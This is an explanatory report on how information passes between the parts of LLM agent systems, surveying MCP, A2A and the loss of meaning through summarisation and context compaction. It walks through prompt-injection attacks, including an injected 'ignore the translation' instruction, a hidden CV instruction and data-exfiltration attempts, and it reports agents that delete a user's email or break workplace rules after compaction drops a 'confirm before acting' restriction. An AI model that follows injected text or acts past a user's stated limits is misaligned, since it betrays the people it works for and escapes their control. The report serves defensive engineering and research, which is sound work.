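# The missing standard for passing information securely between the components of LLM agent systems

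## What passes between the components of an agent system, and what could go wrong?

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that continues whatever text it receives. It repeatedly computes a likely next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from the tokens so far and appends it to them. The model's context is all the text available to it when it produces its next output. A fact or rule can affect that output only if it is in the context or the model learned it in training.

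An LLM agent is a system that uses a large language model to act. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses planning a trip as an example. A language model can write out the best travel plan, while an agent can check the weather, buy the tickets and book the hotel. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent more fully as a system that perceives its surroundings, tracks its state over many turns, carries out multi-step plans, and changes things in the world by calling tools or writing to other agents. A tool is any outside program the agent can use, such as a search engine, a database or a mail server.

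Developers build agents from components, also called modules. A component is any part that receives information and passes it on, and a handoff is one transfer from one component to another. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists four components: perception (reading web pages, documents and mail), reasoning and planning, memory, and action through tools. Chu counts six, separating the model from the planner and adding the interface to other agents and the orchestration software that runs the system. Zhang and colleagues argue against studying components in isolation because the most dangerous threats often arise where components meet, for example when a faulty memory search misleads the planner, but they do not count cases.

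### A mail assistant

In an invented example, a manager has an assistant that answers mail. On Monday, the manager tells it not to share sales figures outside the finance team before Friday. The assistant's mail reader turns incoming messages into plain text, and its memory condenses each day's exchanges into short notes. A language model acts as the planner and decides what to do next, and a mail tool sends the replies. Another department runs a second agent that books meetings.

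On Wednesday, a colleague in marketing emails to ask for a meeting about the quarter and for the sales figures beforehand. The mail reader passes the message text to the planner, and the memory supplies its notes from Monday, which include a rule about the figures. The planner drafts a reply for the mail tool and sends a request to the booking agent, which returns a time. If all goes well, the colleague gets a meeting and a polite note that the figures must wait until Friday. This takes six handoffs, including the one that stored the rule in memory on Monday, and the rule must stay intact through several of them.

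### Handoffs as text

In most agent systems, nearly all of these transfers consist of placing text in another component's context. When a tool returns a result, the orchestration software adds it to the planner's context. Chu observes that the software typically doesn't mark explicitly how far to trust the result. Long-term memory commonly works the same way, with the software searching the stored notes and copying the matches into the context.

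Transfers between agents follow the pattern too, though developers differ over how much text should cross. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, offers a toolkit in which a main agent can start subagents for parts of a task. A subagent normally begins with a fresh context, and the main agent passes it only a single string of text. File paths, error messages and earlier decisions reach the subagent only if the main agent writes them into that string. Only the subagent's final message returns to the main agent, which may summarise it again for the user. In OpenAI's toolkit, the receiving agent sees the entire previous conversation unless the developer sets a filter, according to *Handoffs*, a page of the company's developer documentation. Anthropic's default can leave out a condition that the next agent needs, while OpenAI's can expose material that the next agent has no reason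 to see.

Anthropic's software checks what a subagent sends back for text that imitates the software's own control tags or the opening of a new speaker's turn, and disarms any it finds by inserting a character. If it finds an imitated control tag, or a mention of the settings that govern permissions, it also adds a line that names the match. It never removes or rewords the subagent's text, so an ordinary English sentence telling the main agent to do something would arrive unchanged.

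### One stream for instructions and data

Such a sentence can do harm because a language model reads instructions and data in one stream. Older technologies had the same problem and solved it by separating the two. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how the telephone network once carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. In the 1980s a new standard prevented this by moving the commands to a separate channel. Databases have a similar solution, the parameterised query. The programmer fixes the command in advance and supplies the user's input separately, so the database engine can never run that input as a command.

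Language models have no equivalent, and prompt injection exploits this gap. In a prompt injection, someone places an instruction in data that a model reads, and the model follows it as if it came from its user. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) includes an early demonstration by Riley Goodside. The prompt asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to translate a text into French. The text contained an instruction to ignore that request and produce a mocking phrase, and the model did so.

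Agents mostly face prompt injection indirectly, when an attacker with no direct access to the system writes something that the system will later read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's scoring program to approve it. David C warns that prompt injection may never be fully cured, because a model only predicts the next token and makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions.

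*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves a version of that argument. A model first converts every token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and it uses the same conversion for instructions and data. The theorem is that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented in such a design unless something in the architecture enforces a separation between the two.

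*Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) tries one way to avoid that condition. It trained two models, of about four and seven billion parameters, in two variants each. One variant received the developer's instructions, the user's input and the model's answer as a single stream, and the other received them as separate streams. Neither variant was trained to resist attacks. Injections succeeded less often against the separated variant on nearly every benchmark, at both sizes. This is encouraging for future designs, but a lower success rate is not a guarantee, and the test covered only small models.

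Developers today rely on special tags to mark which text comes from the developer, the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined how well a model's internal activity reflects these tags. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise the tag from that activity. Because only the tag varied, the probe could learn nothing else. They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening. It classified the model's reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85% when the tags were correct and 83% when all tags were removed. When the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in the user's tag, the probability was still 85%, and the probability that the reasoning was user text was only 2%.

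So the model classified the text by how it sounded and almost ignored its label. A probe shows what a model represents, which may not be what it acts on, but here the two were correlated. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out secret data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe found the least confusion to 70% where it found the most. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

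Even a clean separation of instructions from data would not fully solve the problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, points out that agents often have to follow instructions they come across while working, such as a tool's description of how to use it. An agent that treated everything it read as data would be of little use. Web browsers have a similar problem with scripts that a page loads from elsewhere, but a browser can usually identify the address a script came from and restrict what the script does. The origin of an instruction in an agent's context is hard to establish, and the available methods of restricting what it can do work only with some probability.

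### Delivery, format and meaning

Ordinary network security does not solve this problem, and dividing communication into layers helps show why. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three layers. The communication layer delivers the bytes in the right order, detects damage, and can encrypt the traffic and authenticate the two ends. The syntactic layer sets the format, so that the receiver can tell which field holds the task and which holds the date. The semantic layer concerns whether sender and receiver understand the message the same way and whether the action that follows is the intended one.

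A message can pass the lower two layers without fault and still fail at the top. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a travel agent program that asks a booking program for a flight to New York next Tuesday. The message names its sender, its receiver and the task, and any program that knows the format can parse it, but it doesn't specify which of New York's airports is meant. The booking program can guess and risk booking the wrong flight, refuse the request, or ask for clarification. Asking takes at least one more run of a model, and the result may differ each time. According to Fleming and colleagues, the widely used agent protocols MCP (Model Context Protocol, for calling tools) and A2A (Agent2Agent, for exchanging tasks) standardise the structure of messages but not the meaning of their contents.

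Besides ambiguity, Yuan and colleagues assign to the semantic layer the requirement that each piece of information carry its classification and its provenance, the record of where it came from and what it passed through. In the mail assistant, the planner might order the mail tool to attach the quarterly figures to a reply. The order can travel over an encrypted connection, be correctly formatted and leave no doubt about which file it means, and still break the manager's rule. Encryption keeps strangers from reading the order in transit but does not establish whether the planner had the right to give it.

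### What a secure handoff has to keep

Semantic propagation means passing on a message's meaning together with its source, its authority and the limits on its use. A secure handoff has to keep all of these, and the manager's rule is a convenient test of whether it does.

The rule covers only sales figures, exempts the finance team, and expires on Friday. A shortened version can be a fair paraphrase and still change what the planner is allowed to do. If it left out the exemption, the assistant would withhold figures from the finance team, who need them, and if it left out the expiry date, the assistant would still be withholding figures a month later.

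The planner also has to know that the rule came from the manager and the request from someone in marketing. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes how agent software merges text from such different sources into one context, leaving the model with no built-in record of who wrote what or with what privilege. The system also has to keep track of sources through intermediate steps. If the assistant summarizes a stranger's email in memory, the note may look like the assistant's own, but it still depends on what the stranger wrote.

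Knowing who wrote a message does not establish what the writer has the authority to decide. Developers usually settle this by ranking the sources of instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's rules for how its models should behave, describes a chain of command in which every instruction has an authority level. Chu gives the typical order as developer, operator, user and, last, the environment, which includes web pages, incoming mail and tool results. Chu argues that most agent software in effect inverts this order by treating the environment as highly trustworthy. Chu traces every attack on the tool layer in a survey of 116 papers to this inversion, though a single person classified the papers. Other agents have no fixed place in the ranking, because their authority depends on their role. The booking agent may decide which room is free on Thursday,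 but it should have no say in the release of sales figures. Security engineers call the underlying quality integrity, meaning how far one can trust that no unauthorised party has shaped a piece of information.

Finally, a handoff has to preserve confidentiality, the limit on who may learn something. Only the finance team may see the figures until Friday, and the booking agent can find a free hour without them. This requirement can conflict with the need to keep content whole, because copying the entire conversation to the next agent preserves every condition of the rule but may also reveal the figures. One proposed remedy is to attach machine-readable labels for each item's integrity and confidentiality.

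The mail assistant can go wrong in three ways. The memory may shorten Monday's rule to a note that the manager is careful about sales figures, and on Wednesday the planner may send them to marketing because the note doesn't clearly forbid it. An incoming message may contain a hidden instruction to forward the figures to an outside address, which the planner follows as if it came from the manager. Or the planner may pass its whole conversation to the booking agent, which copies the figures into the invitation, where the colleague in marketing reads them two days early.

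## What do MCP, A2A and similar protocols secure today?

A protocol is an agreed set of rules for the form, order and meaning of messages. MCP, for calling tools, and A2A, for exchanging tasks between agents, protect the connection and the message format reasonably well. Neither would enforce a rule that the manager's sales figures stay inside the finance team until Friday, because they can carry such a rule only as ordinary text.

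### A tool call in MCP

MCP connects a client, which is part of the agent's own software, to a server, which is a separate program that offers tools, documents or prepared prompts. The server can run on the same computer or anywhere on the internet. In the mail assistant, the software around the planner would contain the client, and a server would offer the mail tool.

The two exchange messages in JSON-RPC, an older format for asking another program to run a function. A request contains an identifier, a method name and parameters. The response repeats the identifier, so that the client can match it to the request, and contains either a result or an error. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires this format for every message and adds a metadata field.

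Before an agent can use a tool, the client asks the server for a list of tools. Each entry gives the tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema, which is a machine-readable specification of the arguments the tool accepts. The client places these entries in the model's context. When the model picks a tool, it writes the name and arguments, and the client sends them to the server. The server runs the tool and returns the result as text, structured data with named fields, or both. The client then adds the result to the model's context, and the protocol has no rules for what happens after that.

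Schemas catch data in the wrong format. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server that publishes a schema for a tool's output must return structured results that fit it, and the client should check that they do. The client can then reject a result that has a word where a temperature belongs. But a text field accepts any text, whether or not it is true and whoever wrote it. The same document also lists security requirements. Servers must validate inputs, control access and "sanitize" outputs, while clients should check results before the model reads them and ask the user to confirm sensitive operations. The list doesn't define a sanitised output, and a definition would be hard to write because a language model may treat any sentence as an instruction.

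### Permission to call

MCP relies on OAuth for permissions, a widely used standard that lets people give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the sequence. The client sends a request without credentials. The MCP server refuses it and points the client to an authorisation server, the service that issues permissions. The client creates a one-off secret and opens that service in the user's browser. Once the user approves, the browser returns a code to the client. The client exchanges the code and the secret for an access token, a string that it attaches to every later request. A thief who intercepts only the code cannot use it without the secret.

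Anyone who holds a token can use it, so the Model Context Protocol (MCP) limits the damage from a stolen or misdirected token by restricting where it works. When a client requests a token, it must name the MCP server it wants to reach, and that server must reject tokens meant for any other. The protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbid a server from passing a client's token on to another service. If the server needs a second service to do its job, it must get a separate token for that service.

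Authorisation is optional in MCP. Developers who support it over HTTP, the protocol of the web, should follow the scheme. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), which covers connections to remote servers, recommends authentication but does not require it. A server on the user's own machine usually exchanges text with the client directly and takes its credentials from the local environment.

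Even where developers implement the whole scheme, a token's permissions are coarse. Each token carries scopes, which normally name kinds of operation, such as reading files. If an operation needs a scope that the token lacks, the server can name it, and the client requests a new token that covers the old scopes and the new one. An agent's permissions therefore tend to widen as a task goes on. The Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, describes this process as a way of applying existing OAuth mechanisms to long-running agent tasks. In the mail assistant, a scope could allow the planner to send mail, but the manager's rule depends on what the mail contains, who receives it and what day it is.

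### The version of July 2026

The current version of MCP dates from 28 July 2026. It was mainly meant to make servers easier to run at scale, according to the project's announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The project's main software libraries then had close to half a billion downloads a month. In earlier versions, client and server opened with a handshake, and a session identifier could link later messages. The new version removes both. Every request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of a server can answer it without information from earlier requests.

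This removes one target for attackers. Two months earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had warned that someone who hijacked a session could impersonate a legitimate client and insert malicious prompts. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes some weaknesses in parts of the protocol that the July version has changed, but authorisation is still optional, which the NSA also criticised.

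Removing sessions also moves some responsibility to developers. A server that has to remember something between calls, such as a half-finished booking, now returns a handle, an ordinary string that the model copies into its next call. The security company Akamai pointed out that a server can't simply trust these handles when they come back, because an attacker may have guessed or altered them. The final specification advises developers to check on every call whether the caller may use the handle, but doesn't require it.

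The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also tightens the use of OAuth. One rule addresses the mix-up attack, in which an attacker who runs one authorisation server gets a client to send it a code from an honest one. Authorisation servers should now include their identity when they return a code, and the client must compare it with the identity it recorded at the start. Clients must also keep the credentials from each authorisation server separate. The protection against mix-ups is still incomplete, because the client may proceed if a server neither includes its identity nor advertises that it does so. The project expects to require servers to include it in a later version.

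Another change helps the gateways that many companies place between their agents and outside servers. The client must now put the tool's name in the header of each web request as well as in the body, and the server must reject the request if the two names differ. A gateway can therefore block a tool without reading the body. If the tool's developer also copies the recipient's address into a header, which the specification allows, the gateway can block mail to certain addresses. It would still have to read the body to find out whether the mail contains sales figures.

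The July version also documents optional trace identifiers, which follow a convention from OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software. PPC Land's *mcp forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* explains that an engineer can use them to follow one tool call from the agent through the client and the server to whatever the server calls next, and view the chain as a single tree. This is a kind of provenance, but it covers programs and calls rather than the text they return. If a tool returns a page of text that includes one sentence from a stranger's email, the trace does not identify that sentence.

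Two other fields don't reliably convey the source or confidentiality of information. Clients and servers can state their names and versions in the metadata, but the protocol doesn't verify them, and the specification advises against using them for security decisions. Lists of tools and the contents of documents must now be marked "public" or "private", but the mark controls only whether shared intermediaries may cache them. It doesn't stop an agent that reads a "private" document from repeating it to anyone, and the results of tool calls don't carry the mark at all.

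### Cards, tasks and messages in A2A

A2A serves agents that may run on different software and belong to different organisations. One design principle in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is opaque execution, which means that agents work together using declared capabilities and exchanged information, without having to reveal their plans, internal reasoning or tools. Companies can therefore cooperate without disclosing how their agents work, but the sender cannot see what the receiver does with the information.

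An A2A agent describes itself in an agent card, a structured document at a standard address on its website. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the required contents, which include the agent's name, a description, its skills and the addresses where it accepts work. The card can also state which security schemes the agent supports.

To delegate work, the first agent sends a message whose parts can hold text, files or structured data. The second agent can answer at once or open a task, which has an identifier and a status such as working, waiting for input or completed. While the task is waiting for input, it can ask for a missing detail, such as which New York airport the traveller wants. The second agent returns the finished work as an artifact, such as a document or a confirmed booking.

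Credentials travel in the headers of the web request, never in the message itself, according to Tyk's *A2A security*. The calling agent checks the other agent's card to see which schemes it accepts, then obtains the credentials separately before calling. According to Agentic Portal's *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*, version 1.0 updated the OAuth options and added support for mutual TLS, in which both ends of an encrypted connection prove their identity with certificates.

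Version 1.0 also specified how to sign a card. Two programs can write the same card with different spacing or field order, and a digital signature fails if a single character differs. The signer therefore converts the card to a canonical form before signing it with a private key. The receiver repeats the conversion and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if an attacker has changed the address for incoming work.

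Signing a card is optional, and clients should verify any signature they find. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out that verification also needs a policy for which signers to accept, where to get their keys and what to do when someone revokes a key or a card. Without one, an impostor could sign a false card with its own key, and the signature would still verify. The Agentic AI Foundation recommends treating the card as untrusted input, noting that it goes into a model's context and is the client's only guide to where to send work.

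### One meeting request through both protocols

Tyk's *A2A protocol* gives the example of a recruitment agent that asks a calendar agent over A2A to schedule an interview. The calendar agent then uses MCP to search for a free slot. The mail assistant from the previous section can work the same way. On Wednesday, its planner writes to the booking agent: "Find half an hour on Thursday for the manager and a colleague from marketing to discuss the quarter. The sales figures are for the finance team only until Friday."

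The assistant's software fetches the booking agent's card, verifies the signature and sends the message over an encrypted connection with its credentials in the header. The booking agent checks the credentials, recognises the manager's assistant and opens a task. The message's two sentences, a request and a restriction, are in a single text part. A2A does not distinguish between them and has no field for marking the restriction as the manager's rule.

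The booking agent's model reads the text and decides to create a calendar entry. Its MCP client sends the following request to the calendar server, here without the compulsory metadata:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_event",
    "arguments": {
      "start": "Thursday 14:00",
      "minutes": 30,
      "guests": "manager; colleague from marketing",
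      "notes": "To discuss the quarter."
    }
  }
}
```

The calendar server checks that the token is meant for it and that the arguments fit the schema, then creates the entry. The restriction is lost because the calendar tool has no field for it and the model did not copy it into the notes. This does no harm as long as the figures are absent too. But if the planner had sent the figures with its request, the model could have put them in the notes. The calendar server would have accepted them, and the colleague from marketing could have read them in the invitation.

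The answer travels back the same way. Suppose someone in marketing has written in the calendar that their team already has clearance for the figures, and the booking agent repeats this in its reply. The mail assistant receives the claim over an encrypted connection from an agent whose identity it has checked. The planner sees the claim as a statement from the booking agent. Unless the booking agent mentions where it read the claim, the reply doesn't show that it came from marketing.

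A signature on the reply would not help the planner judge the claim. A valid signature shows that someone with a particular private key signed exactly these characters and that nobody has changed them since. The booking agent can sign a false statement, or in good faith sign one it copied from an unreliable source. The signature would identify the last program to handle the claim, but the planner would need to know who first made it and whether that person has any authority over sales figures. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference to the protocol's data types, shows that A2A's standard signature covers only the card. For later messages, the receiver relies on the connection and the credentials.

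| What a handoff has to keep | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy of the channel | Encrypted web connections for remote servers | Encrypted web connections, with certificates at both ends if desired |
| Identity of the caller | Token tied to one server, where developers use authorisation | Credentials of a type that the card lists |
| Identity of the other side | Address and certificate; stated name unverified | Card, with an optional signature |
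| Format | Fixed message form; schemas for arguments and results | Fixed forms for tasks, messages and artifacts |
| Source of a claim inside the text | No standard field | No standard field |
| Conditions on a claim or request | No standard field | No standard field |
| Permitted use and audience | No enforced rule | No enforced rule |

Developers can add their own fields to MCP or A2A, but an added field helps only if the receiver recognises and acts on it. A later section discusses proposals for labels.

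For the last row, the principles of the Model Context Protocol require applications to obtain the user's explicit consent before exposing user data to a server, and not to send it elsewhere without consent. Application developers are responsible for following these principles. The NSA quotes the project's own documentation: "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." The booking agent's reply also fits two warnings from the agency, one about tasks that pass between components without anyone validating their origin, scope or intent, and one about agents that accept another agent's output as valid without checking it.

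### How other protocols compare

In April 2026, Yuan and colleagues compared 18 protocols, including MCP and A2A. They scored each on nine dimensions, three each for the communication, syntax and meaning layers. A protocol received full marks for supporting a function explicitly, partial marks if the support was indirect or depended on the implementation, and no marks for little or no support. The table gives their scores for MCP, A2A and Agora, a protocol that lets agents negotiate the form of their exchanges.

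| Layer | Dimension | MCP | A2A | Agora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Transport | Full | Full | Full |
| Communication | Streaming | Full | Full | Partial |
| Communication | Security | Partial | Full | Full |
| Syntax | Schema | Full | Full | Full |
| Syntax | Lifecycle | Partial | Full | Partial |
| Syntax | Errors | Full | Full | Partial |
| Meaning | Clarification | None | Full | Full |
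| Meaning | Shared context | None | Full | Full |
| Meaning | Verification | None | Partial | Full |

Of the 18 protocols, 13 earned full marks for transport, but only Agora and PXP earned them on all three dimensions of meaning. Yuan and colleagues conclude that designers have largely standardised how agents connect and how they structure messages, but have left individual developers to resolve ambiguity with prompts and custom code. These fixes may work well inside one system, but another company's agent will not share them.

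The researchers based the scores on their own reading of specifications and stated design goals, without testing running systems, and they describe the table as an interpretive summary. Another reader might score some cells differently. For example, the table gives MCP a score of "none" for clarification, although a server can interrupt a tool call to ask the user for a missing detail. A low score is defensible because this feature does not help two programs settle what a request means, but "none" is a strict reading. The table also predates the July version of MCP, which removed the opening handshake that the researchers count as part of the connection's lifecycle.

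A2A's nearly perfect row also needs to be read with care. The security column concerns the channel, and the table has no column for the classification and provenance that Yuan and colleagues expect information to carry. A protocol can therefore get full marks for security and still fail to record who said that marketing had clearance.

*A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, June 2026) classifies nine open-source protocols without scoring them. The nine were chosen because developers actively maintain and demonstrably use them. The taxonomy was built over five rounds, working alternately from the protocols and from concepts, and has five dimensions: whether the other party is an agent or a source of tools and data, what form the content takes, whether the protocol keeps track of an interaction, how the parties find each other, and how flexible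 the message format is.

All the agent-to-agent protocols in the sample mix free text with structured data and keep session state. Most offer several predefined formats, and two let the agents negotiate a format at runtime. Flexible formats could in principle accommodate a condition such as the manager's deadline. But if free text is also allowed, a model can put the condition there, where no program can reliably check it.

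Sander and colleagues name privacy and policy enforcement as research gaps. This is a judgement about the field rather than a count of protocols, because none of their five dimensions measures either one. The judgement is consistent with the MCP and A2A specifications. The two surveys also reached similar conclusions by different methods, though they examined some of the same protocols.

### Handoffs inside an agent

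No protocol in common use covers the handoffs between the parts of a single agent. A2A excludes an agent's internal workings by design. MCP covers the exchange with a tool's server, but not how the client software presents the result to the model or how the memory later shortens it. When memory passes a note to the planner, or a mail reader passes on a message, the agent's developer decides what information accompanies the text. Transfers between a main agent and its subagents follow the conventions of the developer's toolkit.

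A developer can put an agent's memory behind an MCP server, so that each lookup becomes a tool call with a schema and, optionally, authentication. The retrieved note still reaches the planner as text. If a note summarizing Monday's conversation omits the Friday deadline, MCP will deliver it without an error.

Of the six handoffs in the mail assistant, MCP can cover the order to the mail tool, and A2A can cover the request to the booking agent and the reply. The other three take place inside the assistant and go through neither protocol: the mail reader passes the colleague's message to the planner, the memory stores the manager's rule on Monday, and the memory returns the rule to the planner on Wednesday.

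## How does meaning get lost when nobody is attacking?

Meaning gets lost mainly because language models rewrite text as they pass it on. For example, a model may summarize a day's mail for an agent's memory, or a planner may describe a task to another agent. The next component usually sees only the rewritten version, which can omit a condition, make a guess sound certain, or leave out who said something and when.

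*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng et al., 2025) measured what happens when models rewrite the same text many times. It used 150 short texts each from news articles, book summaries and film scripts. A model translated each text from English into another language and back 100 times, and a second model checked the claims in each version against the original. One news item, translated through Thai, was originally about a lorry driver fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car. By the tenth round, it was about a bus being fined. By the hundredth, it was about a small car receiving compensation after a rock hit it and caused an explosion.

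Chains through French lost far less than chains through Thai. Facts also disappeared when the models only rephrased English text, although the prompt asked them to preserve the full meaning. Stricter prompts slowed the loss, and so did a lower temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. At a temperature near zero, accuracy dipped in the first two rounds and then held steady. The models had only seven to nine billion parameters, and few agents rewrite a message 100 times.

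*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested larger models on more realistic work. It gave 19 models long editing jobs in 52 professional fields, from programming to music notation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, then among the strongest models, damaged an average of 25% of a document's content over 20 interactions. Their errors were rare but severe, and nothing in the documents flagged them.

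### Missing context and mismatched words

Meaning can also be lost because the sender never writes it down. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) sorts the failures found in records of multi-agent systems into 14 types. In the latest version, which covers 1,642 records, the six types that arise between agents make up about 32% of failures (about 37% in an earlier version). The rest come from the system's design or from poor checking of results. The 32% is only a loose guide to lost meaning, because it also includes cases where agents drift off the task or act against their own reasoning.

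In one example, an agent that operates a phone service knows what format a username must have but doesn't tell the supervising agent. The supervisor supplies a username in the wrong format and doesn't ask why it fails, so the two repeat the failed login. Failure to ask for clarification alone accounts for 6.8% of the failures.

The two agents also used the word "username" for different things. In the mail assistant, finance might use "sales" for signed orders while marketing uses it for paid invoices, and a message about sales could then pass between their agents without either detecting the difference. There is little evidence on how often this happens. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one case, in which a group of forecasting agents converged on a midpoint, and classes it as closest to a failure in which agents settle on different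 readings of the same target. A later section covers protocols that try to check whether two components understand a message in the same way.

### Context compaction

Every model has a maximum context length. When a long task nears this limit, the agent's software usually has a model summarise the work so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary. Developers call this context compaction.

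Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether a user's restriction survives context compaction. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until they said so. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, they sent a scripted message to continue, which did not authorise any deletion, and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary produced by compaction had lost the restriction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of these (37%), compared with 2 of the other 25 (8%). In one session, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional mail and spam.

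An incident reported in February 2026 prompted this experiment. Summer Yue, whom Business Insider described as Meta's AI alignment director, wrote on X that she had told her agent, the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw, to "confirm before acting" and then watched it race through deleting her inbox. Her post is a personal account rather than a technical investigation, but the experiment shows that compaction can produce this behaviour.

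Estimates of how often compaction drops a user's instructions vary widely. Wang and colleagues planted restrictions in conversations of about 100,000 tokens, and the summaries kept only 17% of them on average. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions and found that the next summary kept 81% of the 269 instructions users had given before a compaction. Part of the gap may arise because many of the planted restrictions had little to do with the surrounding conversation. That can't explain all of it, because Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that occurred naturally in coding tasks, and no method kept more than 28.6% of those. Wang and colleagues also tested mostly smaller, open-weight models, which probably contributes to the gap.

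The average of 81% combines very different results for different kinds of instruction. In the real sessions, summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the work, while a restriction matters only for continuing correctly. An agent can also often recover a forgotten feature by rereading its own files, whereas a restriction, such as the manager's rule about sales figures, may exist only in the conversation.

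*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on tasks with such workplace rules, including a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke a rule while the full text was in its context. After one compaction with a tight word limit, the models broke the rules in 30% of attempts. The rate rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation, but by only 6 points for safety norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as not revealing a customer's social security number.

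Chen also varied which model wrote the summary and which acted on it. When GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, wrote the summary, each of three acting models broke the rules in 7% to 13% of attempts. When DeepSeek-V4, another Chinese model, wrote it, GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 53% of attempts. A careful model therefore can't make up for a poor summary, at least when it has no other source for the rule.

### Weaker rules and firmer guesses

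A handoff can mention a condition but make it sound optional. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, gave agents office tasks that a rule blocked, such as sending out a summary that still needed a security review. After confirming that a reviewing agent had noticed the block, they had one model write a handoff to another, which then chose what to do. In one case, the handoff called the missing approval a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The receiving agent noted that the approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway.

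When the handoff stated the block directly, the receiver never chose a forbidden action. When it left the problem for someone else to deal with, the block lost its force in 76.7% of cases and the receiver chose a forbidden action in 60.8%. Handoffs that simulated several rounds of summary weakened the block even more often, in 97.2% of cases, but led to forbidden actions in only 31.9%. A tester who looked only at the final action would miss most of the cases where these summaries weakened the block. The researchers wrote conditions that put pressure on the rule and told the receiver to treat the handoff as authoritative, so the percentages are not estimates for ordinary offices.

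Rewriting can also make a claim sound more certain than it was. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* describes a chain of forecasting agents that produced a confident probability from thin evidence because the later agents didn't check whether the earlier ones had found anything substantial. In the mail assistant, "finance will probably release the figures on Wednesday" could become "finance releases the figures on Wednesday" in a memory note, and the planner couldn't recover the original uncertainty.

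An agent may retrieve a note from memory weeks after the conversation that explained it, without the note's source or date. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test in which 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model kept a claim but dropped the limits that its source had placed on using it. For example, "ready to share with finance" might come back as "ready to share". The same survey reports that once earlier facts had reversed, memory systems that only add entries did worse than no memory at all, while systems that withdrew contradicted entries stayed accurate.

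### How losses add up over many handoffs

Suppose that each handoff keeps a condition with probability 0.98, and that the outcome of one handoff doesn't affect the next. The probability that the condition survives *n* handoffs is then 0.98^*n*. For ten handoffs this is about 0.82, so a 2% chance of losing the condition at each handoff becomes a chance of about 18% over all ten.

Independence is a rough assumption, because the same model often writes every summary from the same prompt. If it treats a condition as minor once, it will probably do so again, and if it puts the condition in a prominent list, it may keep copying the list. Conditions also differ in how well they survive. At the rates from the real coding sessions, an instruction about what to build has a 94% chance of surviving each compaction, and an instruction about what to leave alone has a 63% chance. For an equal mix of the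 two, raising the average of 78.5% to the tenth power predicts that 9% of all instructions survive ten compactions. Calculating each group separately gives 27%, and nearly all the survivors are instructions about what to build.

Salle and colleagues also ran an experiment that can test the formula. They had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The prompt stated the rules once, so after a compaction the agent had access to them only if the summary repeated them. The table compares the average share of the rules that appeared in the summaries with two predictions. One uses 0.98, and the other assumes that every compaction is as damaging as the first.

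| Compaction | Rules still in the summary | Predicted at 0.98 per step | Predicted at the first step's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 69% | 98% | 69% |
| 10th | 36% | 82% | 3% |
| 15th | 20% | 74% | Under 1% |
| 30th | 12% | 55% | Under 1% |

A value of 0.98 is far too high for restrictions under compaction, and the rate of loss varies. The first compaction removed almost a third of the rules, while the share that remained fell by an average of about 7% per compaction between the first and the tenth.

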